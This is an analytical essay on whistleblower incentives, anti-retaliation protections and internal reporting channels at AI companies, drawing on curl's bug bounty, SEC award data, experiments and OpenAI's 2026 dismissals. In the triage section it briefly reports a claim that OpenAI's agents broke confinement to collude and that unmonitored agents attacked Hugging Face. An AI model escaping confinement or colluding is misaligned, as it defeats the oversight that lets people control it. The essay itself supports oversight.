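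Good reports also exhausted curl's maintainers. The team accepted no reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026). In mid-September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, and the team confirmed it within hours. If she had found it in early July, it would have waited about a month. From 26 October, the maintainers asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where others could help, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*.

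Unlike curl's reporters, employees of an AI company can't return under a new name after a ban, and colleagues will remember who wastes their time. But they have excellent AI tools and access to logs full of odd model behaviour. If a company paid for each confirmed case, an employee could have a model search the logs and draft 500 polished reports overnight. The company should therefore pay once for each underlying cause, however many examples there are, and only after someone has confirmed it. It should also hire reviewers before it announces the bounty.

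Some people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg refused, partly because a fee would also turn away people with real findings. A fee would be even worse at an AI company, where many employees already expect reporting to hurt their careers.

### Payments that depend on the agency

An employee deciding whether to risk her job has to guess what an agency will pay several years later, and the SEC's recent awards show how difficult that is. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

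| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Individual awards vary widely around these averages. When Wang counted the awards in August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of the year's money, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The timing was also uneven. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It then awarded about $70 million of the year's total in the last seven weeks.

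Whistleblowers' advocates blame the fall in awards since 2023 on stingy officials and overly technical denials. Chance also played a part, because a single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total. Awards also depend on how much the SEC collects, because whistleblowers receive a share of that money. The SEC (2026) announced in November that it had obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. Even if whistleblowers had been behind every case and defendants paid in full, awards from those cases could not exceed about $330 million, little more than half of what the SEC awarded in 2023.

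The law obliges the SEC to pay at least 10% once a claim meets the conditions. But officials decide which cases to bring, how large a penalty to seek and whether a tip led to the result. A government that loses interest in enforcement can therefore shrink a bounty without changing the rules. AI policy changes quickly, so a bounty for AI safety would be at least as vulnerable.

One SEC rule limits officials' discretion. If the largest possible award is no more than about $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, the agency presumes she should get the full 30%. An AI scheme could go further by publishing fixed award amounts and setting the money aside in advance. Employees may be more willing to report for a smaller award they can count on than for a much larger one that depends on who runs the agency in five years.

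### What an AI bounty could pay for

Some AI workers can already seek a reward for reporting misconduct. An employee who shows that a company lied to investors about its safety tests could claim an award from the SEC if the sanctions exceeded $1 million. The Justice Department has also used the False Claims Act against government contractors that knowingly broke cybersecurity requirements. An engineer at an AI company that sells to the government might bring a similar suit if the company had falsely promised to protect its model weights.

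These routes cover only lies that cost somebody money. Neither the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nor California's SB 53 offers a bounty. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a single violation could not meet a threshold like the SEC's. Even without the threshold, an award of 10% to 30% of the penalty would be at most $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI.

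Paying a share of penalties also rewards late reports more than early ones. If the researcher reports a weak capability test before release, the company repeats the test, nothing bad happens and there is no fine to share. If she waits until the model has helped someone do serious damage, the fine may be enormous. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but that doesn't give it a way to pay for an early warning that prevented the damage.

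A scheme could pay for findings that reviewers can check. If an employee reports a weak safety test, the scheme should pay once reviewers confirm that the test was inadequate, whether or not a second test shows that the model is dangerous. Otherwise, of two researchers who report equally bad tests, one might be paid and the other not, depending on which model happened to be dangerous. A forecast about a future model can't earn a bounty under this scheme because reviewers can't yet check it.

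The company is a poor judge of which reports deserve payment, since the most useful ones may embarrass its executives. It could refuse to pay for those, or pay generously and expect silence in return. An outside panel with access to the evidence would be more credible, and no payment should require the reporter to avoid talking to regulators or journalists.

Deciding who is eligible for payment is harder. The SEC generally excludes people who learned of a violation through compliance or internal audit work, partly because finding violations is already their job. It makes exceptions, for instance when 120 days have passed since they told the company. An AI company that excluded its safety staff on the same grounds would exclude the people most likely to notice a weak test. But if it paid them for every flaw, they might save problems for the bounty form instead of mentioning them in meetings.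 A reasonable compromise is to pay them only if they first raised the problem in the ordinary way and nobody dealt with it.

The company can also accept warnings from anyone but pay only people to whom it has given access to its systems. This would exclude the equivalent of data miners from payment.

### Comparing four ways to pay

| Payment | Likely effect on false alarms | Likely effect on misses |
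|---|---|---|
| Share of fines | Small increase if claims are costly to bring, large if outsiders can produce them cheaply | Fewer where a law carries heavy fines, little change for dangers that break no rule |
| Fixed sum for a useful report | Probably the largest increase, since trying costs little | Fewer among people with little to lose |
| Legal costs | Little change, perhaps a decrease | Fewer among people unsure whether they may speak |
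| Income support after dismissal | Small increase, mainly from people who expect to lose their jobs anyway | Fewer among people who fear for their income |

Bounties increase B in the formula, while legal help and income support reduce K. Income support also costs little if the company behaves well, because only employees who lose their jobs collect it. However, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report just to qualify. To guard against this, a fund could require that she reported before she had any notice of dismissal and that she reasonably believed what she reported.

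In its quieter year, the invented company received 200 reports, four of them serious, and had 208 hours to spare. If income support brought in one more serious report and ten baseless ones, the team could handle all 11 at its usual standard and would pass on 4.5 serious reports a year instead of 3.6.

Suppose a fixed bounty works twice as well, bringing in two more serious reports along with 100 baseless ones. At the usual standard, the work would take 2,704 hours, but the team has only 2,000. If it copes by switching to the stricter triage standard, it passes on only 4.2 serious reports, fewer than with the weaker incentive. With another 704 hours of staff time, at a cost of $352,000, the company could keep its usual standard and pass on 5.4. On these numbers, the bounty is still worth having, provided the company also pays for the reviewers. Nobody has measured how either payment would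 change reporting at an AI company, so either one could work better in practice.

A lawyer who advises employees before they report should explain what they may disclose and to whom, and leave the technical merits to reviewers who can see the logs. Discouraging weak reports would save review time, since a baseless report takes the team an average of eight hours, or $4,000. If a consultation costs $1,000, the savings cover the cost when a quarter of the people with baseless concerns decide not to report. But if advisers also talked one in a hundred people out of a serious report, expected harm would rise by about $900,000 a year, several times what the company saved.

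A company starting from nothing should first fund independent legal advice and income support, since both help people with real warnings and neither pays anyone for a guess. Outsiders should control the fund, because a dismissed employee can hardly rely on her former employer to keep paying her. Once there are enough reviewers, the company can add a fixed bounty, perhaps as a one-year trial with a published limit on total payments. Public authorities are better suited to paying reporters a share of fines, and should do so only for violations that carry a substantial penalty, such as lying to a regulator about a test.

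## Protecting reporters from retaliation without shielding false reports

Legal advice and income support reduce what an employee loses by reporting, and rules against retaliation are meant to prevent any loss. But a rule that makes reporters hard to fire also gives employees who expect to be fired a reason to report something.

### How often employers retaliate

Near and Miceli (1996) found retaliation rates ranging from 6% to 38%. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) cites this range as evidence that employers differ in their attitude to whistleblowers. The 20% risk assumed earlier for the researcher with $2 million in equity falls within the range, but retaliation usually costs the employee less than $2 million. According to National Law Review, US courts also count poor performance reviews and exclusion from key projects as retaliation.

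People who expose large corporate frauds seem to fare much worse. In Dyck and colleagues' study of 216 alleged frauds, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names were known said that their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and someone whose company thanked her is less likely to be named in a fraud case. The 82% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to an engineer who tells her company about a weak test, though she may have heard stories like these.

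US law offers a remedy after retaliation, but it is slow and uncertain. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety rules, also handles retaliation complaints under many whistleblower laws. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, found that in six months of the 2020 pandemic OSHA dismissed or closed 54% of retaliation complaints without investigating them and resolved only 2%. Some of the uninvestigated complaints surely had no merit, but nobody can tell how many.

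### What happens when losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) measured how much the fear of dismissal deters reporting by studying large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but don't change the rules on reporting. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, so at least some of the additional complaints were justified. The effects came mainly from companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely.

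An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law completely preventing whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. It also ruled out the possibility that the higher benefits had caused more misconduct.

If reports to the invented company rose by 36.9% from its quieter year, it would receive 274 instead of 200. About 5.5 of them would be serious if the new reports were as likely to be serious as the old ones. At the usual triage standard, reviewers would forward 4.9 serious reports instead of 3.6, but the work would take 2,453 hours and they have 2,000. With the stricter standard, they would have time to spare and would still forward 3.8. Protecting reporters therefore helps slightly even without more reviewers, and considerably more if the company pays $227,000 for the extra 453 hours.

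The 36.9% figure is an extrapolation from changes in benefits to a world without any job losses. It also comes from ordinary workplaces, where an inspector can often see the hazard. An AI researcher may care far more about her equity than about unemployment benefits, so a company that wants the same effect should promise to let reporters keep their equity if it dismisses them.

### An experiment on protection and false reports

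Field data rarely show how much misconduct goes undetected, so Mechtenberg and colleagues built a laboratory game in which they could observe all of it. Students at the University of Hamburg played in groups of four. An employer could break a rule for profit, which harmed a passive third party. An employee saw what the employer had done and could report it, truthfully or not. A prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and decided whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

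Half of the employees were randomly assigned to be weak performers, whom the employer could profitably replace. The employer could dismiss anyone in one version of the game, but in the other could not dismiss an employee who had made a report of any kind.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak performers who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% |
| Strong performers who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% |
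| Weak performers who reported when there was no violation | 23% | 81% |
| Strong performers who reported when there was no violation | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Share of violations that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protecting reporters from retaliation led to more true reports and many more false ones. Prosecutors then investigated fewer reports, and more violations went undetected.

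The payoffs explain part of this. Investigating cost a prosecutor 10 points if the report was true and 20 if it was false, while ignoring a report cost 20 points if it was true and nothing if it was false. If t is the share of reports that are true, investigating pays when

10t + 20(1 − t) < 20t

which means that t must be above two thirds. Without protection, 71% of reports were true and investigating was worthwhile on average. With protection, 58% were true and it wasn't.

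But false reports can't fully explain why prosecutors investigated less often when employees had protection. In another version of the experiment, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the violation. False reports became rare and 76% of reports were true, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of them, compared with 93% when nobody had protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how credible reports are when they know reporters have protection.

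That suspicion is probably the more important finding for an AI company. On the figures used earlier, investigating a report of a weak capability test is worthwhile if the report has a 0.5% chance of being right, so a fall from 71% to 58% would not matter to a reviewer with time to spare. But a reviewer who has heard that people report to save their jobs might dismiss good reports anyway. The company can reduce this risk by not telling reviewers whether a reporter has had a bad performance review. Employees may also notice if reviewers stop responding. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) points out that employees hold back partly because they doubt regulators will investigate.

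The experiment almost certainly exaggerates the number of false reports. Employees lost nothing by making a false report in the game, whereas doing so in real life can damage a career, as Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A report was also only a yes or a no, so the prosecutor had no details to check. Finally, the game protected reporters from dismissal for any reason, whereas real laws forbid an employer to dismiss someone because of a report but still allow it to dismiss a reporter who was failing at the job.

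Protecting only people whose reports investigators confirm would remove most of the incentive to lie, but it would be a bad rule in practice. Confirmation can take years. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal of Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer, before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her. The rule would also give no protection to a researcher who made an honest mistake or to anyone who warned about a model the company had not yet built.

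### Why acting on every report exposes its author

Anonymity helps protect reporters from retaliation, but an investigation may still reveal who made the report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, a wrongdoer can threaten the person who might report him. If the authority acts on every report and never acts without one, any action reveals to the wrongdoer that someone reported him. He can then threaten to retaliate only if a report is made, and people stop reporting. To keep receiving reports, the authority has to make its response less predictable by sometimes acting without a report or sometimes not acting on one.

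Consider a team of five people who run a dangerous-capability test, and a manager who has told them that somebody will suffer if investigators ever come. Let a be the chance of an investigation if one of them reports, and b the chance if nobody does. The manager suspects n people equally and punishes one of them at random after any investigation. Reporting then increases a team member's own risk of punishment by

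(a − b) ÷ n

| Company's policy | Added risk if all five could have reported | Added risk if only one had seen the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every report and nothing else | 20 points | 100 points |
| Investigate every report, and recheck 30% of other tests at random | 14 points | 70 points |
| Investigate 80% of reports, and recheck 30% of other tests at random | 10 points | 50 points |

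The added risk falls as a and b get closer, because an employee who may be punished anyway has less to gain from silence. The threat also becomes less useful to the manager, who would often punish someone when nobody had reported.

For AI safety, it is much better to raise b than to lower a. A company that ignores a fifth of its reports at random will miss a fifth of the real warnings in them. Random rechecks take staff time, but they also find weak tests that nobody reported. If the company runs 40 dangerous-capability tests a year, rechecking 12 of them at 60 hours each would take 720 hours and cost $360,000. Investigators could also add a reported test to the next batch of random rechecks, so that the manager sees only a routine check. They couldn't wait for the next batch if the launch was a week away.

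The company can also increase n, the number of people who can read the logs. Raising it from one to five cuts the added risk under the first policy from 100 points to 20, a bigger improvement than any of the random checks provides. But wider access makes leaks more likely, and a company may have good reason to limit who sees the results of a biological-weapons test.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. For some workers, the survey system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so anyone whose answer appeared as a complaint could plausibly deny having made one. Compared with asking directly, this raised reports of physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%, both from below 2%, and reports of threats by 45%, from 9.9%. Leaving out the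 names of the worker's team and supervisor had little effect, which suggests that removing identifying details is a weak substitute for deniability.

Managers can still work out the true rate. If the system turns a share g of all answers into complaints at random, and the recorded rate is R, then

true rate of complaints = (R − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If a survey randomly records 20% of "no" answers as "yes", and 26% of all recorded answers are "yes", then about 7.5% of workers meant to complain. An AI company could use the same method to ask its staff whether they had seen a safety test whose result they didn't trust. The answers would not show which test was bad, and disciplining anyone because of them would be unfair. But they could justify rerunning a team's tests, which harms nobody.

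Boudreau and colleagues also found that victims of sexual harassment were often the only ones on their team. If one team member reported harassment, the chance that a second did was only 8%. A rule that requires two accusers would therefore miss most cases. Such a rule could also miss flawed tests if only one person had read the logs, so a company should not wait for a second reporter before investigating.

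### What each form of protection does to honest and malicious reporters

Anonymity protects people before anyone retaliates, while most legal tools work afterwards or change what people expect to happen.

| Tool | Honest reporters | Malicious reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way anonymous reporting | Can answer questions without giving a name, though colleagues may still guess | Risk little by lying, but follow-up questions can expose an invented story |
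| Reversed burden of proof | Can win a case without proving the manager's motive | Gain time, but lose if the employer recorded their poor work before the report |
| Ban on gag clauses | Can go to a regulator without risking a lawsuit or their equity | Can also reach the regulator more easily, but gain no protection for lies |
| Independent counsel | Learn what they may disclose and to whom | Learn what a knowingly false report could cost them |
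| Penalties only for knowingly false reports | Can afford to be wrong | Face punishment if evidence shows that they knew |

An employee who sues normally has to prove why her employer acted, and the employer holds most of the evidence. But under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove that it had other good reasons. Under California's SB 53, she must first show that her report contributed to the decision to act against her. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

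Under either rule, a weak performer could delay dismissal by filing a report, but the employer can defend itself with dated reviews and warnings from before the report. This will be hard for managers who never document poor performance. The same records also protect honest reporters. A researcher with three years of good reviews can show that her bad one came a week after her report.

Gag clauses are a separate obstacle, because a reporter who keeps her job may still face a claim for breach of contract. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the main federal AI bills also bar agreements that force workers to take future disputes to private arbitration. Such agreements keep retaliation cases out of public view, so other employees can't learn from them.

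The EU Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. The penalty should go no further, because at the median confirmation rate in the NAVEX data, a company that punished people for unconfirmed reports would punish more than half of its reporters.

If lies are rare, even a penalty meant only for liars can fall mostly on honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are lies and investigators identify half of the lies. If they wrongly conclude that 2% of the honest reporters lied, the company will punish 5 liars and about 20 honest people. If it requires evidence strong enough to cut that error rate to 0.1%, it will punish about one honest person for every 5 liars. A message in which the reporter admits making the story up would be strong enough, but proof of a motive to hurt a rival would not.

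### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that the reason was "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against anyone.

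The timing supports her account a little, but someone who raises a safety concern can also mistreat a colleague. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions from that. A reversed burden of proof would have required OpenAI to show when it learned of the alleged discrimination, what evidence it had, and how it had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. If a colleague had complained about her, he was entitled to protection too, and a company can't suspend every complaint against a person who has raised a safety concern.

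Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and that the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement. According to ABC News, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

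The researchers dispute this. Korbak had dealt with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job, and that the company objected to how he had communicated with it but gave him no details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

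*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), adds details from the researchers' side. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. All three researchers say they believe their contacts with outsiders stayed within their jobs. Koch and his co-authors, who help whistleblowers for a living or have worked inside an AI lab, side firmly with the researchers. They point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed a White House accord committing it to work with an outside evaluator.

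As of 12 October, OpenAI had published no evidence that would let an outsider judge its accusations. It may have good reasons, since the evidence could contain the secrets it accuses the researchers of mishandling. Details of an unpatched vulnerability or of a model's defences could help an attacker, and a company has to be able to dismiss someone who passes them on carelessly. But OpenAI didn't say in its statement which policy each person broke, or whether anyone had told them beforehand that the policy applied to their work with METR.

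The researchers also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely, which could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three. If the reporting rate fell from 40% to 30%, the company would deal with a quarter fewer serious problems.

### Drawing the line between secrets and warnings in advance

Whistleblower laws might not have settled the dispute. METR is a private organisation, so SB 53 doesn't protect reports made to it. An employee who told METR more than her company wanted might therefore have no protection, even though the company had asked METR to investigate.

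A company that works with outside evaluators therefore has to decide what its staff may tell them before anyone needs to know. It could set the boundary by recipient:

- **A regulator or the employee's own lawyer:** anything relevant to the concern, including confidential documents, but not model weights or working attack code, which a regulator can demand from the company.
- **An evaluator under contract:** anything within the written scope of the evaluation. For the rest, the employee asks a named person, who answers in writing within one working day.
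- **Other companies and the public:** only material that the same person has cleared, apart from disclosures that the law protects.
- **Material received by mistake:** no punishment for an employee who reports the mistake within a day and doesn't use or pass on what she saw.

Under rules like these, Korbak's case would mostly be decided by comparing his messages with the scope of METR's investigation. Balesni would have had a written clearance to show, or OpenAI could have shown that he never asked for one. Wang would have been protected if her account is accurate. A malicious employee would gain little from these rules, because someone who sends a rival the design of a new model has clearly broken them and can't plausibly call it a safety report.

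The named person should not be able to keep an evaluator from learning about a danger by refusing every request. The evaluator could ask for a list of refusals, with reasons, and note in its published findings if the company withheld something important.

The company could also ask an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge, to examine any proposed dismissal of someone who had reported a concern or worked with an evaluator in the past year. If the evidence called for urgent action, the company could suspend the person's access on full pay during the review. The reviewer could read the confidential material and publish only whether the company had proved its case. This would give colleagues more reliable information than conflicting statements on X from the company and the employee.

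## Setting up the internal channel and sorting what comes in

Protecting employees from retaliation achieves little if their reports go to someone who can't judge them or who wants them dropped. A company has to decide in advance who reads each report, in what order, and who makes the final decision.

Suppose the researcher who thinks a dangerous-capability test was too weak has five weeks until the model launches. In that time, her concern may have to pass through ten steps: an informal question, a report form, an acknowledgement, a check for conflicts of interest, triage, expert review, a decision, an answer to her, an appeal and the board.

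### Asking before reporting

She could start by asking a named safety contact outside her team whether anyone has run a stronger test. If someone has, the contact can tell her in ten minutes, and the company avoids a false alarm. But an informal chat can also end with a vague assurance and no record that she asked. The contact should write down the question and the answer, and offer to turn the question into a report if it is still open after five working days.

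Some employees won't ask even that. AIWI, Karl Koch's initiative, interviewed current and former staff for *AI Companies*, its open call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Many did not know or understand their company's system. One person found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedure at all, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. People who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to AIWI, so these answers may not be typical. Still, a company can easily address both complaints by publishing the procedure and sending everyone to the training, so that attending reveals nothing.

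Employees can also seek a second opinion outside the lab. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mentions Third Opinion, a service through which insiders can anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. This could keep an employee from filing a mistaken report, but it could also wrongly reassure someone with a real warning, because the expert can't see the logs.

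### A short report form

The form should help reviewers check a concern without making the reporter prove it. Eight questions fit on one page, and the reporter could answer them in about ten minutes.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What worries you? (the only required answer) | The biological-weapons test was too weak to show what the model can do. |
| Where could a reviewer check this? | In the settings and logs of the 3 March run. The model got two attempts at each task and no search tool. |
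| How do you know? | I read the logs myself. |
| What would show that you are wrong? | A run with 50 attempts and a search tool that gives about the same score. |
| What could happen if nobody acts? | We might release a model that helps an amateur make a weapon. |
| When will it be too late? | On 14 April, when the model launches. |
| Whom have you told, and what did they do? | I raised it at the release meeting. Nobody ordered another run. |
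| Who should not handle this report? | The head of the launch, and my manager, who works for him. |

Asking the reporter what would prove her wrong probably improves report quality more than any other question, because investigators can use her answer to check the report. Someone who has invented a flaw will find the question awkward, since any specific answer would help investigators expose the lie. An honest reporter may not know what to write either, so if she leaves it blank, reviewers should ask her about it rather than dismiss the report.

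The form shouldn't ask for a probability, a legal provision or copies of documents. OpenAI (2026) lists taking documents outside its IT systems as misconduct unless the law protects it, so a form that required attachments could lead an honest employee to break company rules. The form can ask where the evidence is instead, which works just as well.

Her answers could also identify her. If only five people have read the logs, answering "I read the logs myself" narrows the possible reporters to those five. The person who receives the form should remove that answer, and her answer about who she has told, before passing the form to technical reviewers.

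### Acknowledging reports and checking for conflicts

A member of staff, not just an automatic message, should acknowledge the report within two working days. This has little effect on false alarms, but an employee who hears nothing may think nobody has read her report and give up. If she reported anonymously, the acknowledgement should include the first follow-up question, since fewer than a third of anonymous reporters at a typical company ever log back in.

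The check for conflicts of interest has to come before the technical review. A sensible rule would exclude from that review anyone who owns the launch, ran the test or appears in the report, and anyone who works for them. These people can still supply facts. For example, the tester knows best why the model got only two attempts, and there may be a good reason.

A strict rule against conflicted reviewers can leave a company without a qualified one, especially shortly before a launch, which occupies most of the people who understand the test. The company should then borrow a reviewer from another model's team or hire an outsider rather than waive the rule. Conflicted reviewers are quick and send few false alarms on for investigation, but they can also dismiss a real warning just by giving a plausible reason why the test was adequate.

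### Triage by severity, urgency and checkability

Triage staff can rate each report on how bad the harm could be, how soon it could happen and whether anyone can check the claim. The ratings determine what happens next.

| Severity | Urgency | Can reviewers check it? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Harm possible within days | Yes or no | Someone on call pauses the test or cuts off access the same day, and checks afterwards |
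| High | A later deadline, such as a launch | Yes | Experts investigate and finish before the deadline |
| High | No immediate danger | Not yet | Reviewers check the parts they can and send the rest to the executive who has to decide |
| Low | Any | Yes | The responsible team fixes the problem and sends evidence within a month |
| Low | Any | No | Staff file the report and reopen it if a similar one arrives |

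The most urgent reports need the least evidence, because pausing a test for a day is far less disruptive than postponing a launch. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI had caught its agents breaking confinement to collude, yet failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A report that agents have broken confinement should lead to a pause even if the reviewer thinks the breach is probably harmless.

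Urgency should also affect the order of investigations, and it can matter more than the size of the expected loss. Suppose a team has two reports that would each take ten days to investigate. The first report has a 10% chance of being right and concerns a weak test of a model that launches in six months. The second has a 5% chance of being right and concerns missing network monitoring in an evaluation that is already running. Each problem, if real, carries an expected loss of $50 million, and acting today would avert half of it.

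The first report looks twice as valuable, at $2.5 million compared with $1.25 million. But waiting ten days costs nothing in its case, while every day that the evaluation runs unwatched reduces the share of the loss the company can still avert by, say, 2 percentage points. That costs 5% × $50 million × 0.02, or $50,000 a day. Starting with the weak test would therefore waste $500,000, and starting with the monitoring would waste nothing on the other report. In the notation of the earlier investigation rule, reviewers should take reports in order of

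p × L × (daily fall in e) ÷ c

As before, L should come from the severity class, not the reporter's estimate. Reports that would do no harm if delayed can wait for a quiet week, provided someone has written down the date when delay would start to do harm.

Dismissing a report in the highest severity class should require two reviewers to agree. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses one serious report in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will dismiss the same serious report only one time in a hundred. Colleagues with the same training make similar mistakes, so the real improvement will be smaller. Requiring two reviewers to agree also lets through more false alarms, so the company should reserve this rule for the highest class.

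### Expert review and the decision to act

Experts inside the company know its systems and can start at once, but they may share the testers' assumptions. Outside experts are less likely to share them, but they need access and time to learn the system. In either case, the company should ask about each checkable claim separately, because experts asked "Is this a valid concern?" are prompted to give an opinion about the reporter.

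Suppose the new run doubles the model's score, and someone has to decide whether to delay the launch. The head of the launch would have to weigh a definite delay, which everyone will blame him for, against a harm that may never occur. A senior person with no stake in the launch will miss fewer real dangers but may also delay it for trivial reasons, because that person has nothing to lose from a delay.

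One way to handle this is to let the independent decision-maker pause the launch and give the launch's head two days to appeal to the chief executive. A chief executive who overrules the pause should sign a short statement accepting the risk and giving the reasons. Warnings often stall after investigators have confirmed them, and a signed statement at least shows later whether someone accepted the danger or neglected it.

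### The answer, the appeal and the board

The company should then tell the researcher what reviewers found on each claim, what it will do and by when. She may notice that they examined the wrong run, and can correct them before they miss a real problem. Or she may learn that another team had already done a stronger series of trials, so next time she will know whom to ask. Without this feedback, the company will keep getting the same false alarms.

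If she disagrees, someone who took no part in the first review should hear her appeal. The company can allow one appeal per report and ask her to point to a mistake or new evidence. The overloaded company from earlier misses 1.2 serious reports a year under its stricter triage standard. Suppose half of the people whose serious reports were wrongly dismissed appeal, and so do a tenth of those with baseless reports. The second reviewer spends four hours on each appeal and reopens half of the serious cases and 5% of the others. Appeals and the resulting investigations would take about 290 hours, which the team just has time for, and the company would miss 0.9 serious reports a year.

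The board needs a summary of all reports, including dismissed ones, and immediate notice when managers and reviewers disagree about a severe danger. Reports about the chief executive should go directly to the board. Sending every report there first would cause delays, because directors meet only a few times a year and would send most of the reports back to the same technical staff.

### What California requires

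California's SB 53 makes part of this procedure compulsory for large developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the rules for lab staff. A large developer must run the anonymous channel and tell the reporter every month how the investigation stands and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused in the report.

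SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for finishing an investigation or give the reporter a right to appeal. With five weeks until the launch, the company might update the researcher only once, and it could truthfully tell her only that the investigation is continuing. The directors might first hear of her report two months after the release. A company that wants to catch problems in time has to set its deadlines by the launch date rather than on a fixed schedule.

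### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures differ

OpenAI's current policy seems to be the one from January 2026. Anthropic's dates from February 2026, and a page Anthropic updated on 2 December still linked to it. The policy works with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, which were last revised in July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
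|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that the company's AI could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Informal step | Discussion in the course of normal work | Informal outreach, separate from a formal report |
| Usual recipient | Compliance, directly or through a hotline it manages | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Alternatives | For misconduct, also managers, HR, Legal and Security | Others, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer |
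| Question for reviewers | Misconduct: did anyone break a law or policy? Safety: did the right people decide on sufficient information? | Did the company breach its policy? |
| Type of review | Misconduct: formal investigation. Safety: a review that is expressly not one | Investigation, with corrective action if the report proves right |
| Timing | Misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days. Safety: no deadline | Prompt investigation |
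| Board | Compliance may escalate a safety concern to a board committee | Quarterly updates on all reports, prompt notice of a confirmed breach with a material safety risk |

OpenAI's policy is much broader. It covers gaps in testing, weak safeguards and new risks from a model's capabilities, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Reporters need only a reasonable belief that the concern "needs to be further addressed", which is an easier standard to meet than a reasonable belief that disaster will follow. They can report anonymously and answer questions through the hotline, the Integrity Line, which the company opened in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

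This breadth comes with a weaker review. OpenAI explains that safety concerns can involve good-faith disagreement, and that the process exists to help the company make better decisions. That explanation is reasonable for a dispute about whether to build a model at all, but it is a poor reason to withhold a formal investigation from a claim that someone can settle by reading a log.

The division between the tracks is also unclear. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for handling severe risks, counts as a safety concern. But intentionally violating an AI safety policy counts as misconduct, as does any violation of a law on safe AI development. A large developer that breaks its published framework may also be violating one such law, SB 53. A report about a skipped test could therefore go to either track, depending on what Compliance thinks the tester intended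 before anyone has investigated.

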